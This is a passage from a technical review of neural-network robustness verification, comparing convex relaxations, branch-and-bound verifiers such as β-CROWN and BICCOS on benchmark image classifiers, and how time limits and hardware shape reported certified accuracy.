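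The search for the more computationally intensive verifier stopped at a coarse tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius. For the same architecture with certified training, the recorded improvement was exactly one such step, from 0.1532 to 0.1608. The experiment therefore measures small improvements poorly, but a 5% tolerance cannot explain why PGD's distance on that network was still 1.4 times the proved radius.

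The other experiment measured error under attack on the MNIST test set. It also included the exact mixed-integer search described earlier, with a limit of one hour per image. The table shows some of the results, converted to accuracy in percent, all for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

| Training | Radius | Attack accuracy | True robust accuracy, from exact search | Certified, best relaxation | Certified, greedy |
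|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63 | 51.33–79.57 | 34.30 | 24.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 95.83 | 94.22–95.82 | 89.96 | 86.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14 | 65.63–83.75 | 38.41 | 28.66 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61 | 85.55 | 82.76 | 81.68 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 42.71 | 40.15 | 39.83 | 33.15 |

For the network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.1, the best relaxation reduced the gap from 55.5 to 45.7 points. The exact search proved 65.63% of the images robust, so at least 27.2 of the remaining 45.7 points came from the relaxation. Adversarial examples that the attack missed account for at least 0.4 points. The cause of the other 18.1 points is unknown because the exact search ran out of time.

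The results were different for the networks with certified training. At a radius of 0.3, the best relaxation left a gap of 2.88 points, of which 2.56 came from adversarial examples that PGD missed and only 0.32 from the relaxation. The greedy verifier had fallen 7.00 points short of the exact answer, so solving the relaxation optimally removed 95% of that shortfall. It removed 78% at 0.2 and 90% at 0.4. The improvement was small only at 0.1, from 3.87 points to 2.79.

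Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the relative improvement is larger at large radii but give it little weight, because these networks are inaccurate even without an attack. The network for radius 0.3 misclassifies 39% of unchanged digits. These networks are also the easiest case for a relaxation, since their training rewarded tight relaxation bounds. Even so, the gap to PGD overstates how loose the best relaxation is on them.

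### Testing the inference

The theorem implies that no layer-wise method can certify more than 38.41% of the test images for the adversarially trained network at 0.1. This limit does not depend on an attack, so a stronger one would not change it. But the theorem does not show how far the limit is below true robust accuracy. The argument relies on the experiments for that gap, which could be 30 points for one network and almost nothing for another.

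PGD alone could not have shown that loose relaxation caused the gap, because a weak attack would also produce a large gap. The exact search confirmed the cause for some small, fully connected MNIST networks. For the convolutional networks and all of CIFAR-10, the evidence consists of PGD distances on ten images per dataset. If PGD overestimated those distances by 20%, a ratio of 2.8 would fall to 2.3 and a ratio of 1.4 to less than 1.2. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe where the ratio is large, but much weaker where it is near 1.4. For comparison, the pool of seven attacks mentioned earlier overestimated distances by 2% to 5% on average, though on different networks.

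Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, computed the same best bound on other networks, using the first 1,000 test images for each. On a fully connected MNIST network with ordinary training, DeepPoly proved 160 images robust and the best layer-wise relaxation proved 201, while 842 survived PGD. Solving the relaxation optimally therefore closed only 6% of the gap between DeepPoly and PGD. On a large convolutional MNIST network with certified training, it raised the count from 652 to 743, while 831 images survived PGD, so it closed 51% of the gap. The benefit of solving the same relaxation better thus depends heavily on the network and its training.

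### Getting past the limit

The barrier applies only to methods that fit its assumptions, and Salman and colleagues pointed out several ways to avoid those assumptions. Using a separate range for each unit leaves out how units in a layer vary together, and every unstable ReLU adds some slack. Later methods reduced one or both of these sources of looseness.

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the outputs of several ReLUs jointly. In the earlier one-input example, h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(x − 0.5, 0) and the margin is 0.2 + h₁ − h₂. Separate triangles allow h₂ to exceed h₁, which gives a lower bound of −0.05. A joint relaxation can include the inequality h₁ ≥ h₂, because every pair of outputs the network can produce satisfies it. The bound then rises to the exact value, 0.2, without splitting.

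Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead relaxed each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. A small network analysed by Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrates the difference. Two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

which is the larger of the two and never exceeds 1. The triangle uses only the range of x₁ − x₂, from −1 to 1, and gives an upper bound of 1.5. Taking the two inputs into account separately adds the inequality h ≤ 1 − x₂ for the ReLU's output h, and the upper bound becomes exactly 1.

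There can be exponentially many of these inequalities, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time, so a verifier can add them as needed. On the fully connected network where the best layer-wise relaxation had proved 201 images robust, this method proved 429. A faster version proved 279 and took 9 seconds per image, compared with 50 for the full layer-wise calculation. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) later introduced a solver that runs on graphics processors and handles an equivalent relaxation by keeping only a small set of the inequalities at a time.

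Semidefinite relaxation starts by writing the ReLU with a product:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

It then arranges the products of all pairs of unknowns in a matrix. Requiring every entry to be a true product would make the problem as hard as before, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the unknowns has a negative square. Because the matrix contains products of different units in the same layer, it captures dependencies between them that separate triangles lose. Salman and colleagues note that neither relaxation is always tighter, and that the triangle is better when a layer has only one unit. Semidefinite relaxation is also slow. Wang and colleagues report that one implementation took two to three hours on a graphics processor to rule out one wrong class for one image.

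Mao and colleagues proved that joint relaxations also have a limit. In their simplest example, the first layer of a network can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. The relaxation's lower bound therefore cannot rise above 0, no matter how many units of a layer it covers jointly.

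Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem in general. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct networks on which even the tightest relaxation of that many consecutive layers has an arbitrarily large error. These networks are worst cases built for the proof, so they do not show how large the gap is on trained networks.

Branch and bound removes the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit still applies to their bound for each case, but each split removes one triangle, and the bound is exact once every unstable unit has been split. Mao and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the tightest joint relaxation of each layer never needs more cases than separate relaxations, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

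A verifier can examine fewer cases and still take longer. On 100 verification problems for one CIFAR-10 network, branch and bound with the solver from De Palma and colleagues examined an average of about 12,000 cases in 382 seconds and timed out on 7% of the problems. With the same rule for choosing splits, the method from Wang and colleagues averaged about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. The times come from separate papers, so hardware may explain part of the difference, but the looser bound used by Wang and colleagues was fast enough to compute to make up for needing over 40 times as many cases.

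Extrapolating from the best result of one class of methods can be misleading, as results on a small convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training show. At a radius of 0.12, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that DeepPoly proved 162 of 1,000 images robust and the best layer-wise relaxation proved 242, while 746 survived PGD. Someone who thought 242 was close to the limit of verification would have expected about 500 images to remain unresolved. A year later, Wang and colleagues proved 727 of the same images robust, and 732 survived their own PGD attack. The relaxation had therefore prevented at least 485 robust images from being verified.

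The same verifier did worse on a fully connected MNIST network with layers of 200 units. It proved 73.5% of the images robust, while 91.1% withstood PGD. The convex relaxation barrier cannot explain this gap, because branch and bound is a complete method.

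## Seven networks measured from 2020 to 2025

The verifiers discussed so far were mostly tested on different networks, images and hardware, so progress over time is hard to follow. The closest thing to a long record comes from seven small image classifiers that researchers have used to test new verifiers since 2020. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) introduced them to test SDP-FO, a verifier that uses the semidefinite relaxation described earlier. "Verification-agnostic" means that the networks were not trained to be easy to verify.

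Standard solvers for this relaxation need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. SDP-FO instead improves the multipliers of the dual problem by gradient steps. Each step needs an eigenvector of a very large matrix, which SDP-FO approximates with repeated passes through the network, so it never stores the matrix. An exact eigenvalue calculation at the end keeps the result sound despite the approximation. Even so, Wang and colleagues put the time to verify 200 images at 5,400 hours on a graphics processor.

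### The networks

The seven networks use two architectures. CNN-A has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a fully connected layer of 100 units, an output layer, and about 200,000 parameters in total. CNN-B has the same number of layers but uses 32 and 128 filters and 250 fully connected units, which gives it about 2 million parameters and twice as many activations as CNN-A. One CNN-A network classifies MNIST digits. The other six networks, four CNN-A and two CNN-B, classify CIFAR-10 images.

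The suffixes describe the training. "Adv" stands for adversarial training. "Mix" means that the training loss averaged the losses on adversarial examples and on unchanged images, which raises ordinary accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. A final "4" means that the training attack had a radius of 4.4/255, twice the usual 2.2/255. This makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. CNN-B-Adv-4 classifies 72.0% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 80.3% for CNN-B-Adv. All six CIFAR-10 networks are tested at a radius of 2/255, and the MNIST network was trained and tested at a radius of 0.3.

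### The scores

The table gives each verifier's certified accuracy in percent, with attack accuracy in the last column. Wang and colleagues published the scores up to and including those for β-CROWN, their own verifier. The next two columns are from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), which introduced BICCOS. The Clip-and-Verify column is from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) and shows that method combined with BICCOS.

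| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
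| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 63.5 |

All columns except SDP-FO's use the same 200 test images per network. SDP-FO was too slow to run again, so Wang and colleagues copied its scores from Dathathri and colleagues, who had used 500 images for four of the networks and measured an attack accuracy of 64.0% for CNN-B-Adv, not 65.0%. A difference of a point or two between SDP-FO and another verifier may therefore come from the choice of images. The sample also affects PRIMA, whose published score on CNN-A-Mix came from a selection of 100 images and was better than the 37.5% that Wang and colleagues got by running the same command on the 200 images here.

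SDP-FO's progress also depends on the baseline. On CNN-A-Mix, Dathathri and colleagues reported 39.6% with SDP-FO, up from 5.8% with a linear-programming relaxation. Wang and colleagues later got 25.0% from the same kind of linear-programming relaxation by first computing tighter ranges for the hidden units. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without a semidefinite relaxation, although the two papers used different samples.

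### What each verifier added

β-CROWN uses the multipliers described earlier to bring the condition behind each split into the bound. Suppose two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, a split requires x + y ≥ 1, and the verifier needs the smallest possible x. Ignoring the condition gives −1. β-CROWN instead minimises x + β(1 − x − y), where the added term is never positive if the condition holds. The minimum over the box is −|1 − β|, so β = 0 gives −1 and β = 1 gives the correct answer, 0. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by switching the multipliers off. On CNN-B-Adv, CROWN without any splitting proved 21.5% of the images robust, branch and bound without β proved 38.5%, and branch and bound with β proved 46.5%. Splitting thus contributed 17 points and the multipliers another 8.

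GCP-CROWN accepts a much wider range of conditions. A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that every real solution satisfies but some of the relaxation's false solutions violate, such as h₁ ≥ h₂ in the earlier one-input example. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a general mixed-integer solver could quickly settle some problems on which the best verifiers timed out, and attributed this to the solver's cuts. β-CROWN could not use these cuts, which can link units in any layers and involve the 0-or-1 variables that record whether each ReLU is on. GCP-CROWN gives every cut its own multiplier, so the bound stays quick to compute on a graphics processor. Meanwhile, the solver runs on ordinary processors with branching turned off and only supplies cuts. When Zhou, Brix and colleagues ran both verifiers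 on the same machine, GCP-CROWN raised certified accuracy from 42.5% to 47.5% on CNN-A-Mix, but by only 1.5 points on CNN-B-Adv. They explain that the solver performs poorly on larger networks and may find no cuts before time runs out.

BICCOS derives cuts from the search itself, without the solver. Suppose branch and bound has proved the case in which units 1 and 3 are both off. Any adversarial example must then have at least one of them on, so a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, where a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. This cut is useless in the same search tree, because every remaining case already has one of the two units on. BICCOS therefore drops the splits that contributed least to the proof and tries the proof again. If it still works with only unit 3 off, the cut becomes a₃ = 1, which also helps in cases where the search has not yet split unit 3. BICCOS can also grow several shallow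 trees with different splits before the main search and share cuts among them. On CNN-B-Adv, the basic version proved 52.0% of the images robust, and the version with several trees proved 52.5%. The default configuration, in which the size of the problem determines whether BICCOS uses several trees and the solver's cuts, reached 54.5%.

Clip-and-Verify tightens the ranges of the hidden units. Verifiers usually compute these ranges once, before any splitting, because recomputing them for every case is too slow. But each split rules out some inputs, so the ranges could be tighter. In the example with x + y ≥ 1, neither input can be below 0, so a quick formula shrinks both of their ranges to between 0 and 1. On this smaller box, the range of a unit that receives x + y − 0.5 shrinks from between −2.5 and 1.5 to between −0.5 and 1.5. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Complete clipping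 applies the condition x + y ≥ 1 directly, which raises the lower end to 0.5, so the unit is always on and needs no split. For a network with hidden layers of the same size as CNN-A's, updating the ranges on a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing them in full.

Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised certified accuracy by 3 points on the MNIST network and by 2 on CNN-B-Adv. Adding it to BICCOS raised certified accuracy by at most one point on three of the seven networks and not at all on the other four. Clipping mainly made BICCOS faster. The average time per proved image fell on six of the seven networks, including a drop from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds on CNN-B-Adv.

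### An unchanged attack and a changed score

The figures in the attack column are the same in the β-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify papers, except that an appendix by Wang and colleagues gives 63.0% instead of 63.5% for CNN-B-Adv-4. They come from PGD with 200 steps. Every reduction in the gap since 2021 has therefore come from verifiers. If PGD missed an image's adversarial example in 2021, that image is still in the gap, because no sound verifier can certify it.

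With 200 test images, one image is half a percentage point. On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS verifies one more image than GCP-CROWN and one more than Clip-and-Verify. These differences are no larger than those between two runs of the same verifier. The next table lists the scores of the three verifiers that appear in more than one paper, in order of publication.

| Network | β-CROWN, three papers | GCP-CROWN, two papers | BICCOS, two papers |
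|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 70.5, 71.0, 71.0 | 70.5, 71.5 | 75.5, 76.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 44.0, 45.5, 45.5 | 48.5, 48.5 | 49.0, 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0, 46.5, 46.5 | 48.0, 48.5 | 48.5, 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 41.5, 42.5, 42.0 | 47.5, 47.5 | 48.5, 48.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 50.5, 51.0, 51.0 | 54.5, 55.0 | 56.0, 56.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 46.5, 47.5, 47.0 | 49.0, 49.5 | 54.5, 51.0 |
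| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 54.0, 56.0, 55.0 | 58.5, 58.5 | 62.0, 59.5 |

Most scores changed by one or two images. β-CROWN's scores on two networks rose by three and four images after 2021, and BICCOS's scores on the two B networks also changed by more than two. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS fell from 54.5% in the paper that introduced it to 51.0% in the Clip-and-Verify paper, a loss of seven images. The later paper's best score on this network, 51.5%, is still 3 points below BICCOS's original score. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, because the images are the same.

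Both papers set a limit of 200 seconds per image for this network, but a slower machine gets through fewer cases in that time. Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the scores for β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv changed by only half a point between the two papers. A different configuration of BICCOS seems a more likely cause. Its new scores of 51.0% and 59.5% on the B networks are close to the basic version's 52.0% and 60.0% in the original paper, where the default configuration reached 54.5% and 62.0%.

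The discrepancy greatly affects how BICCOS is judged. On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS leads GCP-CROWN by 5.5 points in one paper and 1.5 in the other. The discrepancy also changes the apparent trend. A graph of the latest published scores would show the gap widening from 10.5 to 13.5 points between two papers, even though each reported an improvement over earlier verifiers. Any date projected from the series depends on which scores are included.

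A later run's failure to find a proof again matters less for what is known about the network, because a sound proof remains valid. If the original run was sound, at least 109 of the 200 images are robust, and true robust accuracy on the 200 images is between 54.5% and 65.0%. Lists of which images each verifier proved robust would also help, because the verifiers together might well have proved more images robust than any one of them did.

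### Small and large networks

On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, CROWN left a gap of 14.5 points and BICCOS left 1.0, or two images. On the MNIST network, the basic version of BICCOS closed the gap by proving 76.5% of the images robust, the same share that survived PGD. The default configuration proved 75.5%. The basic version's result shows that PGD found an adversarial example for every image in the 200-image sample that had one. A gap of zero on 200 images is still compatible with one of about 1.5 points on the full test set.

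CNN-B-Adv had the same kind of training as CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, yet BICCOS left a gap of 10.5 points on it, or 14.0 in the rerun. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues noted that SDP-FO's gap was much larger on the B networks, and in their preliminary experiments the gap kept growing with network size.

Size alone does not determine the gap. With the larger training radius, BICCOS left a gap of 1.0 point on CNN-A-Adv-4 and 1.5 points on CNN-B-Adv-4, even though the second network has ten times as many parameters. Both papers found a larger gap on CNN-A-Mix than on CNN-B-Adv-4. The series has only two B networks, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

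Between SDP-FO and the original BICCOS run, the gap fell by about two-thirds on both networks, from 31.2 to 10.5 points on CNN-B-Adv, the harder one, and from 13.4 to 4.5 on CNN-A-Mix. Despite the larger gap on CNN-B-Adv, every verifier from β-CROWN onwards has certified more images on it than on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, because the larger network is more robust to begin with.

### The images that remain

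Pairing the seven networks with their 200 test images gives 1,400 problems. CROWN left 421 of these unresolved, PRIMA 213, β-CROWN 124, GCP-CROWN 77 and BICCOS 42. This is progress on a fixed set of problems, and faster computers explain little of it. When Zhou, Brix and colleagues reran β-CROWN on their own machine, its score on CNN-B-Adv rose by 1 point, and BICCOS scored 7 points higher than that on the same machine.

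These counts also show that most of CROWN's gap on these adversarially trained networks was room for better verifiers. BICCOS proved 379 more combinations robust than CROWN did, so at least 90% of those that CROWN left unresolved were robust, and at most 10% could be missed adversarial examples. On CNN-B-Adv alone, the verifier accounted for at least 76% of CROWN's gap. Attacks accounted for more of the gap on some of the MNIST networks with certified training discussed earlier.

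The same reasoning does not apply to the remaining 42 combinations. Better verifiers remove robust images from the gap but not images with undiscovered adversarial examples, so the share of the gap due to the attack's failures can only grow unless the attack also improves. Nobody knows how many of the last 21 images on CNN-B-Adv are robust.

Those 21 images are half of those BICCOS left unresolved. Another nine belong to CNN-A-Mix, and none of the other five networks has more than three. A perfect verifier could therefore improve on BICCOS's certified accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any of those five, which is too little to distinguish a major advance from a minor one. Verifiers can still be compared by running time on these networks.

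Progress on these networks may also overstate progress elsewhere. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify are all parts of one tool, α,β-CROWN, and were developed by overlapping teams who have tested on the same seven networks for years. This doesn't make their proofs less valid, but settings that work well on these networks may work less well on others. The gap has also nearly closed for one kind of perturbation. For another kind, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* reports gains of 17 to 57.5 points in certified accuracy over earlier verifiers on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, including CNN-A-Adv.

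## How the time limit sets certified accuracy

A complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. De Palma and Urban (2026) describe branch and bound with a time limit in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. When the bound for a case is not positive, the verifier splits the case if time remains and returns a third answer, "inconclusive", if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues note that most real runs either finish or time out before the verifier has split every unstable unit.

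Certified accuracy counts an inconclusive image in the same way as a broken one, since the verifier has proved neither robust. For a fixed network, radius, verifier and machine, certified accuracy is thus a function of the time limit T:

C(T) = share of test images classified correctly and proved robust within time T

Certified accuracy C(T) never falls as the time limit T grows, so the gap between it and attack-measured accuracy never widens. With a complete verifier, C(T) eventually reaches true robust accuracy. Results tables normally report C(T) at a single T.

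### Three hundred problems and a one-hour limit

A problem set from the first annual verification competition, in 2020, shows how much the outcome at a fixed time limit depends on the verifier. It has three CIFAR-10 networks (Base, Wide and Deep) with 100 problems each. Every problem specifies an image, a radius and one wrong class to rule out. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on this set with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the share of problems that timed out and, in brackets, the average time in seconds.

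| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 68% (2,850) | 46% (2,418) | 40% (2,302) |
| BaBSR | 36% (2,368) | 49% (2,871) | 39% (2,751) |
| OVAL | 16% (662) | 6% (280) | 1% (95) |
| ERAN | 5% (806) | 9% (632) | 0% (546) |
| BaDNB | 7% (309) | 4% (166) | 0% (11) |
| β-CROWN BaBSR | 6% (226) | 3% (118) | 0% (6) |
| β-CROWN FSB | 3% (118) | 2% (78) | 0% (6) |

MIPplanet is a mixed-integer solver. BaBSR solves a linear program for every case and splits the ReLU with the highest estimated benefit. FSB, a later splitting rule, takes the few ReLUs with the highest estimates, computes a bound for each and splits the one that improves the bound most. On Base, timeouts fell from 36% with BaBSR to 3% with β-CROWN FSB.

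Wang and colleagues ran only their own verifier and took the other figures from earlier publications, so part of the improvement comes from hardware, including the move from CPUs to GPUs. The timeout shares also don't measure the gap between attack-measured and certified robustness, because the radius varies from problem to problem, each problem covers only one wrong class, and a verifier can solve a problem by finding a counterexample as well as by proving robustness.

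### Reading a plot of problems solved against time

Papers often plot such results as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the share of problems solved within that time on the vertical axis. The time axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 seconds is as wide as the step from 360 to 3,600. Zhou and colleagues swap the axes in the Clip-and-Verify paper, so the curve there rises steeply instead of flattening when a verifier runs out of easy problems.

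If each timeout counts as the full limit, the average time is the area above the curve on an ordinary time axis:

average time = ∫ (1 − share solved by time t) dt, from t = 0 to the limit

The table alone shows that the curves for ERAN and OVAL cross on Base. ERAN solved 95% of the problems and OVAL 84%, but ERAN's average time was longer, so its curve ends higher despite having more area above it. At some shorter time limit, OVAL therefore solved more problems than ERAN, and a paper using that limit would have ranked OVAL above ERAN.

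The average is also a poor measure of how long a typical problem takes. Three timeouts of 3,600 seconds account for 108 of the 118 seconds that β-CROWN FSB averaged on Base. The other 97 problems averaged about 10.5 seconds. With the older splitting rule, the average was 226 seconds, almost entirely because three more problems timed out. The problems it solved averaged about 10.7 seconds.

The end of the curve matters most for the gap. Both versions of β-CROWN solved over 90% of the problems on each network within 10 seconds. On Base, the remaining 3,590 seconds therefore added fewer than 7 points for the FSB version. When the curve is this flat near the end, a moderately longer or shorter limit would hardly change the score. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, the limit cut off proofs the verifier was about to find, and a little more time would close part of the gap.

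Some papers average runtime only over the problems a verifier solved, which can make a better verifier look slower. On oval22, a competition set of 30 problems, Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS verified 25 in an average of 31.7 seconds. With clipping added, it verified 27 in an average of 46.5 seconds. If the first 25 took as long as before, two extra proofs of just under four minutes each would explain the increase.

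A curve of certified accuracy against running time gives the correct result for a shorter time limit only if the verifier runs the same way whatever its limit. For some small MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget tightening the ranges of hidden units before branching. A run with a shorter limit would have started branching sooner, with looser ranges.

### Why doubling the time buys so little

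Suppose a proof needs k splits and each split doubles the number of cases. The verifier then has to bound 2ᵏ cases. If it handles r cases per second, the largest k it can manage within T seconds is

k = log₂(rT)

Doubling the time limit T adds exactly 1 to k, the number of splits the verifier has time for. On Base, β-CROWN FSB examined an average of about 208,000 cases in 118 seconds, or 1,760 per second. At that rate, an hour is enough for 22 splits, two hours for 23, a day for 27 and a year for 35. By comparison, the small MNIST network with adversarial training described earlier had an average of 546 unstable units per image.

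Each split also doubles the number of cases for faster verifiers. BaBSR examined about 0.43 cases per second on Base, so an hour was enough for 10 splits. β-CROWN FSB examined cases about 4,000 times as fast, which allowed 12 more splits because 4,000 is roughly 2¹². That was still enough to remove most of the timeouts, because many problems evidently needed a number of splits in that range.

In real search trees, some cases close after two splits and others after thirty, so k is only a rough measure of difficulty. The gain from a longer time limit depends on how many images lie just beyond the current one. If each additional split certifies another 1% of the test images, every doubling of the time limit raises certified accuracy by 1 point, and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. A verifier that leaves a 10-point gap at 200 seconds per image would then need ten doublings,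 or 57 hours per image, to close it, assuming that every remaining image is robust.

Better bounds help by reducing the number of splits a proof needs. On a set of control problems called lsnc, Zhou and colleagues used complete clipping to cut the total number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, which in this model saves almost five splits. The time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer to bound.

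### Changing the limit on fixed problems

Few studies run the same verifiers on the same problems with two different time limits. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) did so in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, while comparing eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from the literature. They ran every verifier with its default settings on 100 images per network, at a radius of 0.012 and with a limit of one hour. They then compared verifiers that use graphics processors with those that do not, at equal rental cost. The graphics machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour, so they cut its limit by that factor, to about 77 seconds.

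The table shows how many of the 2,500 problems on ReLU networks without max-pooling each GPU-based verifier solved, by dataset. MN-BaB combines branch and bound with relaxations that cover several ReLUs jointly.

| Verifier | MNIST, 1 hour | MNIST, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 1 hour | CIFAR-10, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
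| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |

Cutting the time limit by 98% reduced the number of problems β-CROWN solved by two on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10. BaDNB solved 115 fewer on CIFAR-10, a drop of 4.6 percentage points, or a little under one point for each halving of the limit.

These counts include counterexamples. This hardly matters on MNIST, because 2,143 of β-CROWN's answers were proofs and the longer limit added at most two more. On CIFAR-10, the verifiers together proved only 102 images robust and found counterexamples for 2,262, so the totals are a poor guide to certified accuracy. β-CROWN proved only about 60 images robust, so nine more proofs would be a substantial gain.

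A better search order can also speed up finding counterexamples more than completing proofs. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but to prove an image robust it has to rule out counterexamples in every case, whatever the order. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) visit the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first. They report speedups of up to 80 times on CIFAR-10, and the method is particularly efficient on problems that turn out to have a counterexample. A large speedup on a mixed set of problems can therefore leave certified accuracy almost unchanged.

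Many problems went unsolved for reasons other than the time limit. β-CROWN left 253 MNIST problems unsolved after an hour. König and colleagues attribute 251 of these to software errors or unsupported network structures and two to timeouts. Memory can also be the limit. The verifier nnenum ran out of memory on 746 MNIST problems when it had 3 gigabytes. With 30 gigabytes, the memory failures disappeared, but 667 problems timed out instead.

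Running a second verifier can be a better use of extra time than running the first for longer, though the gains are modest. With an hour per problem, VeriNet, which does not use a graphics processor, solved 1,799 of the MNIST problems, and nnenum solved 1,754. Together they solved 1,817 in the same total time, with half an hour each. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet and another verifier, Neurify, solved 963 problems with half an hour each, while Neurify alone solved 915 with an hour.

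### The limits that papers use

Published limits range from a minute to several days.

| Study | Problems | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| De Palma and Urban | Explanations for image classifiers | 60 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers | 100 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv | 200 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 residual network | 300 seconds |
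| Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 20 minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | Base, Wide and Deep | 1 hour |
| Zhou and colleagues | Control systems | 3 days |

The longest limit is 4,320 times the shortest, or about 12 doublings. Even for the same verifier and network, the gap measured at the shortest limit could differ considerably from the gap measured at the longest.

The three-day limit allowed some proofs that no other limit in the table would have. Zhou and colleagues wanted to prove that neural controllers for a simulated drone and other systems remain stable over a large region of starting states. Without clipping, the verifier could not complete the drone proof in three days. Relaxed clipping succeeded after 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping after 22 hours and 1.1 billion. For a larger version of the drone problem, only complete clipping succeeded,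 after 29 hours.

Spending three days on a proof is reasonable for a controller that needs only one, but at three days per image, a test set of 1,000 images could take more than eight years on one machine. Researchers therefore set time limits for image classifiers based on how much computing time they have for the whole test set, and a timeout is weak evidence that the verifier could not resolve a particular image if given longer.

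### What a paper has to report

Gaps from different papers are comparable only if each paper states its time limit and what the limit applies to. Ruling out all nine wrong classes for a CIFAR-10 image takes nine proofs, so a limit of one hour per class can allow nine hours per image.

A paper that reports certified accuracy also has to state the hardware, including the number of processors, because a machine that bounds twice as many cases per second has the same effect as doubling the time limit. In the comparison on the seven benchmark networks, Wang and colleagues gave β-CROWN one graphics processor and one ordinary processor, while PRIMA had one graphics processor and 20 ordinary ones, so a second of running time allowed different amounts of computation for each.

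A verifier may have stopping rules besides the time limit. β-CROWN also stops when its list of open cases reaches a maximum length, to avoid running out of memory. De Palma and Urban mention a cap on the number of splits or cases as an alternative to a time limit. Such a cap makes a result easier to reproduce on another machine, but it is a poor basis for comparing verifiers. On Base, the active-set verifier described earlier averaged 12,000 cases. A cap at that number would have stopped β-CROWN after about 5 seconds.

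A paper should report timeouts separately from counterexamples, memory failures and software errors. More time can resolve a timeout, but it cannot turn a counterexample into a proof or make a verifier support a new kind of layer. The most useful addition would be the verifier's answer and running time for every image. If the verifier's search does not depend on the time limit, readers could then calculate certified accuracy at any shorter limit and see whether it had levelled off before the run ended.

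## How training opens and closes the gap

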